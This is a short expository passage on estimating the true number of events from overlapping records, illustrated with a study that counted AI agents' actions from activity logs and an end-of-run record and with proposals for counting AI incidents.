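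The analyst can show how much the estimate depends on assuming the lists are independent by multiplying the estimated number of missing cases by an assumed odds ratio between the lists. In the example with 1,000 and 800 incidents, the lists contain 1,600 distinct incidents, and the formula estimates that 2,400 more are missing. An odds ratio of 2 raises the missing cases to 4,800 and the total to 6,400. Reaching the true total of 40,000 would take an odds ratio of 16, and nothing in the two databases would suggest such a high figure.

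A source that misses cases for different reasons is more valuable. Theodoro tested this with AI agents whose true number of actions, between 316 and 353 per run, was known. Two activity logs lost entries in the same outages. Estimates from their overlap were too low by 54 actions on average, and their 95% intervals contained the true number in only 10 of 277 runs. Theodoro then added a record of what the agents had changed by the end of the run, which did not depend on the logs. The intervals now contained the true number in 269 runs. (Theodoro had excluded another 23 runs, mostly because of timing problems.)

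Even with that source, estimates can be wrong if the logs tend to miss the same actions it does. In a separate simulation, Theodoro made the logs 20% more likely to lose the actions that the final record couldn't show. The share of intervals containing the true number fell to 19%, although the intervals were hardly wider than before. For AI incidents, insurance claims or mandatory collision reports could serve as the final record. But journalists may also never hear about a harm that leads to no claim or collision report, and the overlap between those records and news coverage wouldn't reveal the gap.
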